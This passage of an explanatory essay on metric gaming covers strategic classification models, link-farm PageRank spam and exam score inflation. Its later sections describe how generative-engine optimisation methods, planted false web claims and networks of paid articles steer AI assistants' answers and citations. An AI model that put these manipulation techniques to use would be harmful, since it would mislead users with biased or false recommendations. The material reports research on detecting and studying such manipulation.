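The average cost of gaming matters less here than how much that cost varies between agents. If a share p of the shops can game, the variance of 1/c is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. At β = 2, the squared correlation is 0.74 when a tenth of the shops can game, 0.5 when half can, and 0.74 when nine tenths can. Spreading a trick to every shop can therefore repair the metric it damaged, but the average shop's spending on gaming rises across these three cases, from 0.2 to 1 to 1.8.

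*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the general problem. It distinguishes an agent's "natural action", which is what the agent would do if nobody were judging, from its "gaming ability", which corresponds to 1/c. An observer sees only the combined result. As the stakes rise, that result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the table's bottom row, quality accounts for 20% of the variation in scores and gaming ability for the other 80%, so the scores mainly measure how cheaply a site can buy links.

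They also show that letting more people see a score can make it less informative for those who already use it. If employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and lenders may learn less from them.

Gaming ability is often related to quality, and the same amount of gaming does much more damage when lower-quality agents tend to be better at it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) suggests that pupils with good schooling also tend to have better help with test preparation, while sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At β = 2 in the example above, the squared correlation is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between quality and gaming ability. It is 0.75 if ρ is 0.5, and only 0.25 if ρ is −0.5.

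A correlation across the whole population can also be a poor guide to the top of a ranking, which is the part that search users see. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers changes as the selected fraction shrinks. If the metric's error is normally distributed, the correlation falls very slowly. If large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, it can turn negative, so that the highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. With such errors, they suggest, even a metric with a correlation of 0.99 may be unsafe for selecting fewer than about the top 14%.

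Gaming can easily produce errors like these, because an agent whose cost is close to zero adds a very large amount to the metric. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one agent in a hundred adds more than 100β and one in a thousand adds more than 1,000β. The variance of 1/c is then infinite, and the formula gives a correlation of zero for any reward, however small.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that a metric's error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, instead construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selecting harder on the metric then drives the goal's expected value towards its minimum. They note that they have not modelled an adversary. However, a market in which the least scrupulous sellers buy the most reviews would have roughly this structure.

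### Thresholds and bunching

Many decision rules have a pass mark instead of a payment per unit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in two moves. The decision-maker first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker wants to classify people by their original features.

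One example starts from research showing that pupils from homes with many books do better at school. If a school counted books at home when choosing pupils, parents could fill the attic with unread ones. Suppose the school requires 100 books, a place is worth £500 to every family, and a book costs £10. A family with 51 books spends £490 to reach 100. A family with 50 doesn't buy any, because the books would cost as much as the place is worth, and a family that already owns 100 has no reason to buy more. Afterwards no applicant owns between 51 and 99 books, and many own exactly 100.

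A reward for each extra point leads everyone to raise their score, and if this is equally hard for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount and the distribution keeps its shape. When the reward depends on reaching a threshold, only people just below it raise their scores, and only by enough to reach it. This is called bunching, and researchers often check for gaming by looking for the gap it leaves below the threshold and the pile above. The pattern is good evidence that people responded to the rule but weak evidence of how they responded, since a pupil who studies until she can just pass adds to the same pile. A smooth distribution doesn't prove honesty either, because people who are unsure where the threshold lies, or can't control their score exactly, will aim above it and blur the pile.

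The school can correct for the gaming by raising the mark to 149. A family with 100 books then buys 49 more, a family with 99 gives up, and the school admits exactly the families it originally wanted. But those families may each have to spend up to £490 on books nobody reads. The correction also works only if £10 matters equally to every family. Rich parents who care half as much about £10 will buy up to 99 books, so they can get in with as few as 50 of their own.

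Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is roughly the price of where the agent ends up minus the value of where it started, as with the books. For general costs, they show that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve, unless P equals another class of problems called PLS. These results are about worst cases, and a school with one threshold and one kind of book faces an easier problem.

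### Estimating a rule when people respond

Decision-makers usually get their rules by fitting a formula to old records. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) ask how decision-makers should change the fitting. They assume that the old records are clean, that future agents will manipulate what they report, and that everyone faces the same known costs.

Suppose a lender's records give the formula 10 + 2x for a borrower's creditworthiness, and c = 1. The slope is the reward for raising x, so β = 2 and each new borrower raises their x by 2. The formula then overrates each of them by 4. Lowering the constant from 10 to 6 corrects this without changing the slope.

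The answer changes if the cost of manipulation depends on its size relative to the true figure. Hennessy and Goodhart think this more realistic for company accounts, where adding £1 million to profits is easier for a large firm than for a small one. The cost becomes c·m²/(2x), and the agent adds βx/c, an amount proportional to x. Now the lender has to reduce the slope. The new slope s must satisfy

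s + s²/c = 2

With c = 1, this gives s = 1. Each borrower then doubles the reported figure, so multiplying it by half the old slope gives the same prediction as before.

The general method is to test each candidate formula on an altered copy of the old records. For each candidate, the statistician works out how the people in the records would have manipulated their figures if they had faced that formula, substitutes those figures, and measures the error. The best formula is the one with the smallest error. The usual check, cross-validation, fits a formula on part of the records and tests it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that it cannot detect the error manipulation would cause, because nobody in either part was responding to the formula.

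The corrected formula predicts as well as it would if nobody manipulated anything, but people still spend resources on manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a statistician who ignores this spending will choose larger coefficients than one who counts it as a loss to society, and that these larger coefficients provoke more manipulation.

When some agents can game a metric more easily than others, no correction recovers all the information about quality. Frankel and Kartik give an example in which quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Based on ungamed data, the decision-maker would give the metric a weight of 1. Once agents respond to that weight, the expected squared error in judging quality is 1, the same as if the decision-maker ignored the metric and treated everyone as average.

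The decision-maker could collect new data and refit the formula repeatedly. In this example the weight would go from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle at 0.68, where the formula fits the behaviour it causes. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than this. Here it is 0.59, which reduces the error from about 0.32 to about 0.29. At that weight, the latest data would always seem to justify relying on the metric more, so the decision-maker has to resist raising the weight. A single large search engine might manage this. A bank competing with many others probably can't, since its rivals would use the data it was neglecting.

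Refitting produces most of the improvement in that example, but it can also fail badly. If gaming ability varies three times as much, the same equations never settle, and the weight keeps jumping between about 0.87 and 0.13. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, found the same instability in a simulation with three features. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 once people responded to it. With repeated refitting, the error was still alternating between about 11,600 and 565 after a thousand rounds. A formula that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of 1.94. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the danger, so the size of the gap means little, but a real decision-maker who refits every year could get caught in the same cycle and attribute it to changes in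 the world.

### When a rule produces improvement

So far the agent has had only one way to raise its score, and it did nothing to improve quality. Most agents can choose among several ways, and their choice can affect quality.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. On a flat salary, a teacher who likes the job may divide the week sensibly between arithmetic and essay writing. A bonus for arithmetic scores rewards extra time on arithmetic but not on essays, so the teacher moves time from essays to arithmetic. The arithmetic is real teaching and the scores may be accurate, but the pupils can still end up worse off. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a reward for the measurable part of the work.

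An example from Miller and colleagues shows how much depends on whether two activities help or hinder each other. Let X be a pupil's understanding and Z a test score, and suppose the rule pays 1 for each point of Z. The cost of changing them by a and b is

½(1.25a² + 2ka·b + 1.25b²)

where k measures how one activity affects the cost of the other. If k = −0.75, working on understanding makes the score easier to raise, and the pupil's best response raises understanding by 0.75 and the score by 1.25. If k = +0.75, the two compete for the same hours. The score again rises by 1.25, but understanding falls by 0.75. The decision-maker sees the same rule and the same gain in both cases.

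Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a decision-maker can choose a rule that makes an agent do the right thing (*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, 2018). The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the decision-maker sees only the features those actions produce. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

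Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If the two marks count equally, studying still adds 2 points, but cheating or copying adds only 1.5. The student will study as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

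Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. Half an hour of each raises both marks by 2.5 points, more than an hour of studying would. No set of weights can then make studying the better choice, and neither can a more elaborate rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a working rule exists exactly when the agent can't get better features by shifting effort away from the desired actions, and that a simple weighted sum is then enough.

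Campbell suggested using several imperfect indicators, an approach Ridgway had doubted. A second indicator helps if honest work raises both and each trick raises only one, provided the tricks are not too easy. It would help little if a school could raise both by excluding the same weak pupils.

In a single round, agents will never improve if improvement costs more per point than gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that improvement has an advantage when agents are evaluated repeatedly and promoted or relegated between levels, because part of the improvement lasts. If an agent values the next round at a fraction d of this one and keeps a fraction r of what it has gained, the long-run cost of a point of improvement is (1 − d·r) times its immediate cost. For example, if studying costs three times as much per point as coaching in test tricks, and d and r are both 0.9, the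 long-run cost of studying is 0.57 times that of coaching. A well-designed rule can then make studying the better choice. No rule can do so if d or r is low, as for a pupil in the final year of school.

A decision-maker still has to know which actions count as improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) sorts features into two groups, improvement and gaming. In its example of admission to second grade, a change in a child's age counts as gaming because age can be misreported. The model holds gaming features fixed when it calculates whether an applicant has really improved. This works for a false birth date but not for a homework mark, which a child can raise by studying or by copying. Sorting features correctly also requires knowing what causes quality, the difficulty Miller and colleagues identified.

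*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) measures how far the metric can move on its own, so it does not have to label the features. It studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Its index divides the metric's gain from each change a participant could make by the gain in general welfare plus a small constant, then takes the largest result. With a constant of 0.1, a change that adds 5 to both the metric and welfare scores about 1, and one that adds 5 to the metric alone scores 50. Because the index leaves out what the participant would have to give up to make the change, it can reveal an opening for gaming but not whether anyone will find it worth using.

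### How realistic are the assumptions?

The exact numbers in these models depend on the shape of the cost curve, which nobody has measured for most metrics. Hennessy and Goodhart allow costs to rise with any power of m above 1. If costs rise with the cube of m, quadrupling the reward only doubles manipulation. If they rise with the power 1.5, doubling the reward quadruples it. If every extra link had the same price, a shop would buy none while β was below that price and as many as it could find once β was above it. We can safely conclude that gaming grows with the reward, but not that the squares in the formula are right.

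Most of the results also assume that the decision-maker knows the costs of manipulation. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, a formula that assumed double the true costs and ignored how one kind of manipulation affects the cost of another had an error of 10.8. That was more than five times the error with the right costs, but far below that of the ordinary regression. Hardt and colleagues found something similar using spam records from a Brazilian review site, where their method beat a standard classifier even when they misjudged how much spammers would change. In both tests, however, the researchers supplied the manipulation themselves. Björkegren and colleagues later measured real costs in a field experiment in Kenya and found that they differed substantially between people, which the damaging version of the model requires.

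Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that agents calculate perfectly, while Miller and colleagues need them only to come reasonably close to their best response. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) replaces calculation with imitation. A person who would choose a sustainable option anyway can influence the incentives on offer by consistently behaving like someone who needs persuading. This takes no long-term planning, so limited intelligence may restrict how people game incentives without stopping them.

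*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for agents who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what. In the simple cost model, ignorance has much the same effect as cost. It protects a metric when everyone shares it but damages the metric when only some do. For example, if every shop has c = 1 but only half of them know that the search engine counts links, the squared correlations are the same as those in the table.

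The model's least realistic assumption may be that nobody learns. Its agent responds in full as soon as the rule appears, but British banks took years to develop ways round the corset. Someone has to discover a trick before others can copy it or buy it as a service, and c falls as the trick spreads. A metric can therefore get worse for years even if the rule never changes. It may recover later if almost everyone learns the trick, but they will then all be spending resources on it.

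## How do poor web pages reach the top of search results?

A search engine is meant to put the most useful pages first, but it cannot observe how useful a page is to the person who searched. It can record the words on a page, the links that point to it and the results that people click. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that even researchers who evaluate search engines usually rely on clicks and on outside judges' opinions of whether a page is on topic. A page can be on topic and attract many clicks without helping anyone who opens it.

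Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of raising a page's position in search results. Fortune (2024) valued the industry at $76 billion in 2023. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a study of more than 250,000 search results that found 58% were certainly optimised.

Much search optimisation helps searchers. If the owner of a good repair guide gives it a clear title and makes its text readable to the search engine, the guide is no better, but people who need it can now find it. Optimisation becomes gaming when it lifts a page above others that would have served the searcher better. Overall, optimisation may not benefit searchers. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages.

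### From words to links

One of the oldest tricks is keyword stuffing, filling a page with the words people search for, sometimes in white text on a white background. It takes almost no effort, so a ranking based only on words is easy to manipulate. Links looked like better evidence of quality, because most of the links to a legitimate page come from other people's sites.

PageRank, the formula on which Google built its early rankings, scores pages by their links. Imagine someone who browses the web forever. At each step she follows a random link on the current page with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends on it. The number c, called the damping factor, is usually about 0.85. (It has nothing to do with the gaming cost c of the previous section.)

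On a web of N pages, the average score is 1/N. Each page divides a fraction c of its own score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives (1 − c)/N from the random jumps. A link from a high-scoring page is therefore worth more than a link from an obscure one. Fake links from obscure pages can still raise a page's score, because the random jumps give every page a small score even if nothing links to it. A spammer who can create pages easily can link them all to one page and pass these small scores to it.

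### The gain from a spam farm

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a spammer can gain in this way. In their "spam farm", k pages link only to a target page, and the target links back to each of them. Let t be the target's score, b the score of each farm page, and λ the amount that links from outside the farm contribute to the target. Then

b = c·t/k + (1 − c)/N

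t = λ + c·k·b + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = λ + c²·t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and solving for t gives

t = [λ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

This matches their first theorem, except that they write cλ because they measure the outside contribution before damping. If there are no outside links, the formula simplifies to

t = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and 100 farm pages, the target's score is about 46 times the average. A page with no links pointing to it scores only 0.15 times the average, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 310. Each further farm page adds another 0.46 times the average, however many there are already.

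The table shows the target page's score as a multiple of the average page's score, assuming no outside links. In the last column, two spammers with equal farms cooperate, and their target pages link only to each other.

| Pages in each farm | Target doesn't link back | Target links back | Two allied farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 46.5 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 460 | 851 |

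Linking back to the farm pages multiplies the target page's score by 3.6, because the score it passes to them returns through their links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that a single farm cannot do better than this with the same pages. An alliance of two farms can do better without increasing the total score, because less of the score stays with the farm pages and more reaches the two targets.

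Farm pages all cost about the same, because a program can make the thousandth as easily as the first. As with the equally priced links in the previous section, a spammer who finds one page worth making has reason to keep making more until the target reaches the top of the results or the bill for domains and hosting becomes too large.

A link from an outside site can raise a page's score far more than a link from a farm page. Suppose a popular page has 1,000 times the average score and links to 50 pages, including the target. Its link contributes 0.85 × 1,000/50 = 17 times the average score, as much as 133 farm pages would. In practice, farms achieve less than the formula suggests, because search engines combine PageRank with other evidence and can often recognise a farm by the pattern of its links. A link from a real site is harder to recognise as spam.

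### Borrowed reputations

By 2005 spammers were getting links from real sites with programs that left comments on blogs. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), note that these spammers wanted search engines to count the links and did not expect anyone to click on them. In response, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed to ignore any link labelled "nofollow", a label that blog software could add to links in comments. Some bloggers objected that this would also weaken honest links between blogs.

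Mishne and colleagues suggested detecting spam comments by comparing the vocabulary of the blog post, the comment and the page it linked to. A link to a pornographic site in a comment on a personal diary would stand out. The method worked well in a small trial, but a spammer who knew of the test could copy words from the post.

Another approach was to change who could confer a good score. In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank, a version of PageRank in which the random jumps land only on sites that people have checked. The farm and its target then receive nothing from the jumps, and the formula becomes

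t = λ / (1 − c²)

A link farm with no links from outside sites now scores zero, however large it is. But a link that carries trust from a checked site is still worth 3.6 times its direct contribution, so spammers have more reason to obtain one.

Google's current spam policies describe several ways poor pages reach the top of search results. Some spammers buy links, or send people free products in exchange for reviews that include a link. Google allows paid links if the site labels them so that they carry no ranking credit. Other spammers buy the expired address of a respectable site and fill it with unrelated material, such as casino pages on what used to be an elementary school's site. Hackers insert links into other people's pages.

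A spammer can also rent space on a site that is still respectable. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a review of payday loans will rank higher on an educational site than on an unknown one. Google's rule against this applies only when the outside content is there mainly to exploit the host's ranking. A news site may publish a freelancer's recipes with links to cookware shops if it edits and takes responsibility for them. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warned that offending pages might still break the rule if they were moved to another established site. It said that moving them to a new domain was much less likely to be a problem, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

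The penalty depends on where the searcher is. Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), a human reviewer at Google can demote or remove the rented pages, which can leave the spammer worse off than before. Inside the EEA, Google may separate the pages from the host site and let them rank on their own merits. This removes the advantage they got from the host, but Google does not otherwise punish them.

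### Cheap pages

Many pages at the top of search results make money from affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. The site earns the same commission whether its writer tested ten vacuum cleaners or copied the descriptions from the shop. Testing costs money and increases income only if it brings in more readers.

Content farms apply this reasoning by publishing large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. Google's 2011 Panda update targeted such low-quality sites, and *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) calls it the company's first major publicly announced update. Language models have since cut the cost of producing a readable article to almost nothing. Google's policies now forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine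 writes them. Google has to infer the publisher's purpose and the value to readers from features of the pages, which publishers can also change.

*User First Intelligence* (2026) records Google spam updates in August and September 2026. It also cites trade-press reports that since September Google has been sending altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. Altered pages made up 8% of one tracker's results, and the SEO company Ahrefs put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. Site owners use trackers to learn which changes improved their rankings, so false results would make gaming harder, but they would also mislead honest owners and researchers. These reports are second-hand and do not establish Google's motive, though its policies treat automated rank checking as spam.

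### Are search results getting worse?

Bevendorff and colleagues tested the common complaint that search engines are failing to keep out spam. They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by their words alone. ChatNoir searched a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages, 2.35% of which had affiliate links.

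The researchers also categorized the websites that appeared most often. "Review farms" published many superficial product lists alongside some other material, while "spam" sites had no real editorial content.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Frequent sites that were review farms | Frequent sites that were spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
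| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |

Pages near the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer, simpler and more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, but this compares averages at each of the 20 positions, so it does not mean that affiliate links determine where an individual page ranks.

The affiliate figures are weaker evidence of poor quality than they seem, because people who search for the "best headphones" want reviews, and review sites of every standard use affiliate links. More than half of the commercial engines' results were reviews, compared with 39% of ChatNoir's and 7% of the whole collection, so part of the difference in the affiliate figures comes from the commercial engines matching the request better. Nobody rated how useful the individual pages were. The counts of spam sites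 are better evidence, though the two researchers who sorted the sites sometimes disagreed about whether a site was spam, a review farm or an ordinary magazine.

Search results improved in some ways over time but may have worsened in others. Google's updates removed several spam sites, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily affiliated pages fell sharply after September 2022, though affiliate pages partly recovered between updates. On Bing, the same measure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary became more repetitive on all the search engines during the year, so the remaining pages may have been getting worse even as the most blatant spam declined. Some spam sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to product lists copied from Amazon.

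404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* claimed more than the researchers did in their paper. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* was closer to the paper when it compared the results to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Google responded to press reports by saying that the study covered only product reviews, and that it had found Google improving and doing better than its rivals. The study supports both points, but a high rank for a product review is worth a lot of money, so product reviews are a reasonable place to look for attempts to game the rankings.

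Later measurements are less direct. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) studied searches on which there is little reliable information. Only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a search in October 2023 still appeared for the same search in March 2024, yet three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites. Quality may still have changed for particular kinds of search. In a companion study of YouTube, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) classed at least a third of the product-review videos they retrieved as spam or low-quality. Their web data end in September 2023, so they don't cover any later effect of AI-written text on product searches.

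### AI-written answers

Many people now read an answer written by an AI system instead of choosing from a list of links. The system searches the web, passes some of the pages to a language model, and shows the model's answer with a few sources. So site owners have begun competing to appear in the answer.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named this practice "generative engine optimisation" and reported that it could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains that the researchers took the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of them, and gave all five to GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. They measured visibility as the source's share of the words in the answer, with more weight on words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, while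 keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. Since the model always received the rewritten page, the experiment could not show whether a search would have found it.

Martinez separates the chance that an answer cites a page into three parts:

P(cited) = P(system searches the web) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the answer cites the page 1% of the time. A rewrite that raises the last probability from 0.2 to 0.28 is a 40% improvement at that stage. But if it also lowers the chance of retrieval from 0.1 to 0.07, the page is cited slightly less often than before. Something similar happened in SAGEO Arena, which Martinez describes as a test that included the retrieval stage. Rewriting the main text of pages reduced their presence among the top 20 retrieved by about 9% and their final citations by about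 6%.

Most early methods of altering a page did little, even once the page had been retrieved. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested methods such as adopting a more authoritative tone or adding statistics. They used about 1,900 queries in six areas, from shopping to news, and measured how much earlier the answer cited the altered page. Only three of 54 combinations of method and area brought a significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On retail products, the best method moved a citation up by an average of 0.36 places, whereas putting the unaltered page first among those the model read moved it up by 2.77. Traditional SEO, which helps a page rank well in the underlying search, therefore mattered much more than the wording.

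The gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same method, approaching zero when all did. This resembles the earlier model, in which every shop buys 20 links and the order stays the same. But both language models date from 2024, and the experiment excluded deliberately deceptive methods.

More recent methods can be much more effective. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with the same specifications and only slightly different prices. One version kept its original description and reviews, and a different automated method rewrote the text of each of the other five. Since the products were otherwise the same, a method whose versions consistently came first was gaming the ranking.

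The version written by CORE, a method that repeatedly rewrites the text in response to the rankings it receives, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. If the text made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The original version came first for 10% of brands on Gemini and for fewer on the other two. But when the researchers gave the same text directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the original came first most often and CORE's version usually came last. A method that manipulates one system may therefore not work on another.

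The results also depended on the order of the pages. When all prices were equal, CORE's success rate on Gemini was 83% with the pages in random order, but below 30% in each of two fixed orders. The researchers supplied the page addresses, so, like Aggarwal and colleagues, they did not test whether an ordinary search would have found the pages.

Martinez proposes four tests for telling helpful optimisation from manipulation. The facts and qualifications must remain true, and readers must be able to verify the evidence. The text must inform the reader, not give the model hidden instructions. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. A page that answers a common question more clearly, with a source for its figures, passes all four.

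In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a method that added statistics failed the second test every time. An automated checker found unsupported numbers in all 80 of its descriptions, including an "18% improvement in heat retention". Moving products with such numbers to the bottom of the ranking removed that method's wins, but it slightly helped CORE, the most successful method in the experiment, because the checker flagged only one of CORE's descriptions.

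### Planted claims and paid articles

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a false claim could enter AI answers. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he published an article on his little-read website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

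Nobody else had written about the subject, so the AI systems had no sources that contradicted Germain. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that ranked her first, but it failed. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because other pages had repeated it by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. The two attempts suggest that a false claim spreads most easily where there is little other information, and can be hard to displace afterwards. Germain also found companies using self-promotional material to influence answers about health and personal finance, where the consequences are more serious.

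In March 2026, a Chinese television broadcast about consumer rights showed a commercial service that, within days, got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the broadcast in *GEOHunter* and investigate a network that sells similar services.

Researchers first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. They collected the names of other clients from the accounts that published these articles, searched for those names, and looked for accounts that posted about the same clients at the same time. They identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms and counted 466,357 apparently paid articles in the 1,985 accounts they analysed. Most of these counts rest on automated labels, though a person who checked a sample from one platform agreed with 89% of the labels.

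The accounts often had names like those of news outlets, but on the video platform Bilibili the median account had only nine followers, so the network evidently did not depend on human subscribers. Articles that recommended or ranked products rose from 16% of the network's paid articles on Bilibili in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. A typical title was a question about which brand of liver-support tablets was best.

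Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants similar questions. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. Both figures apply only to subjects on which the network was active, so they are weak evidence about AI answers in general.

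In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. This does not prove that the articles worked, because some clients might have appeared anyway, and those with more articles did not appear more often. Answers named a client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it, and 15% of the time when they did not, but a well-known brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers. The fictitious product is better evidence of cause because it had no earlier reputation, although a television demonstration is not a controlled experiment.

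Google now treats attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results as spam. Chinese regulators began a campaign against the misuse of AI after the broadcast, and a later bulletin described this kind of marketing as a form of data poisoning. The number of accounts posting paid articles each month did not fall. On Bilibili, the share of the network's articles titled as rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share titled as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%.

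One client, a bicycle brand, kept using ranking articles until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained where the brand "really" stood.

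## How can exam scores rise without more learning?

A school authority wants to know how much of a subject its pupils have learned, but an exam has time to ask about only part of it. The exam is a sample, like an opinion poll. A poll of a thousand voters can predict an election partly because no party knows which voters the pollster will call. A party that knew could campaign to them alone, and the poll would then be a poor guide to everyone else. Schools can often predict what an exam will ask about, because many exams cover much the same ground every year.

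### Sampling a subject

Suppose a subject has 100 topics and the test always draws on the same 40. A pupil knows 20 of the 40 and 30 of the other 60. She scores 50% and knows half the subject, so her score is accurate. Her teacher then spends more time on the tested topics and less on the rest. By the next test she has learned the 20 tested topics she was missing and forgotten 20 of the others. Her score has doubled to 100%, but she still knows 50 topics.

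Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that does not come from a rise in knowledge. In this example, the whole 50-point rise is inflation. In a less extreme case, the teacher also teaches better, and the pupil loses only 5 of the untested topics. She then knows 65 topics, so her score is still inflated even though the teaching worked, because her knowledge has risen by 15 percentage points and her score by 50.

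| | Tested topics known | Other topics known | Share of subject known | Score on the usual test | Score on a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Teaching shifts to tested topics | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 50% | 100% | 58% |
| Teaching shifts and also improves | 40 of 40 | 25 of 60 | 65% | 100% | 71% |

Researchers can't examine pupils on everything either, so they usually look for inflation by giving a second test of the same subject that the school has not prepared for. The last column shows scores on such a test, assuming that half its topics come from the familiar 40 and half from the other 60. The coached pupil's 58% is much closer to the truth than 100%, but still too high. Two tests of the same subject usually overlap, so this kind of comparison can understate inflation.

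### Kinds of test preparation

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classify the ways schools prepare pupils for a test by whether the resulting gains are meaningful. Teaching for more hours, working harder and teaching more effectively produce meaningful gains because they raise scores by raising knowledge. Cheating raises only the scores. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce either meaningful or meaningless gains.

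Reallocation moves time from one topic to another, as in the example. Whether it is gaming depends on what the authority wants. If each tested topic mattered twice as much as any other, the shift would have raised the value of the pupil's knowledge from 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 to 2 × 40 + 10 = 90. But tests often favour what is easy to test. When tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*. Alignment, or matching the curriculum to the test, has the same weakness if teachers drop something important to make room.

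Coaching focuses on features of the test itself. If questions about area always come with a diagram of a rectangle and four possible answers, a pupil can learn to multiply the two numbers on the diagram without understanding area. A little coaching can make a score more accurate, for example by explaining an unfamiliar answer sheet to pupils who know the subject, but coaching beyond that is mostly gaming.

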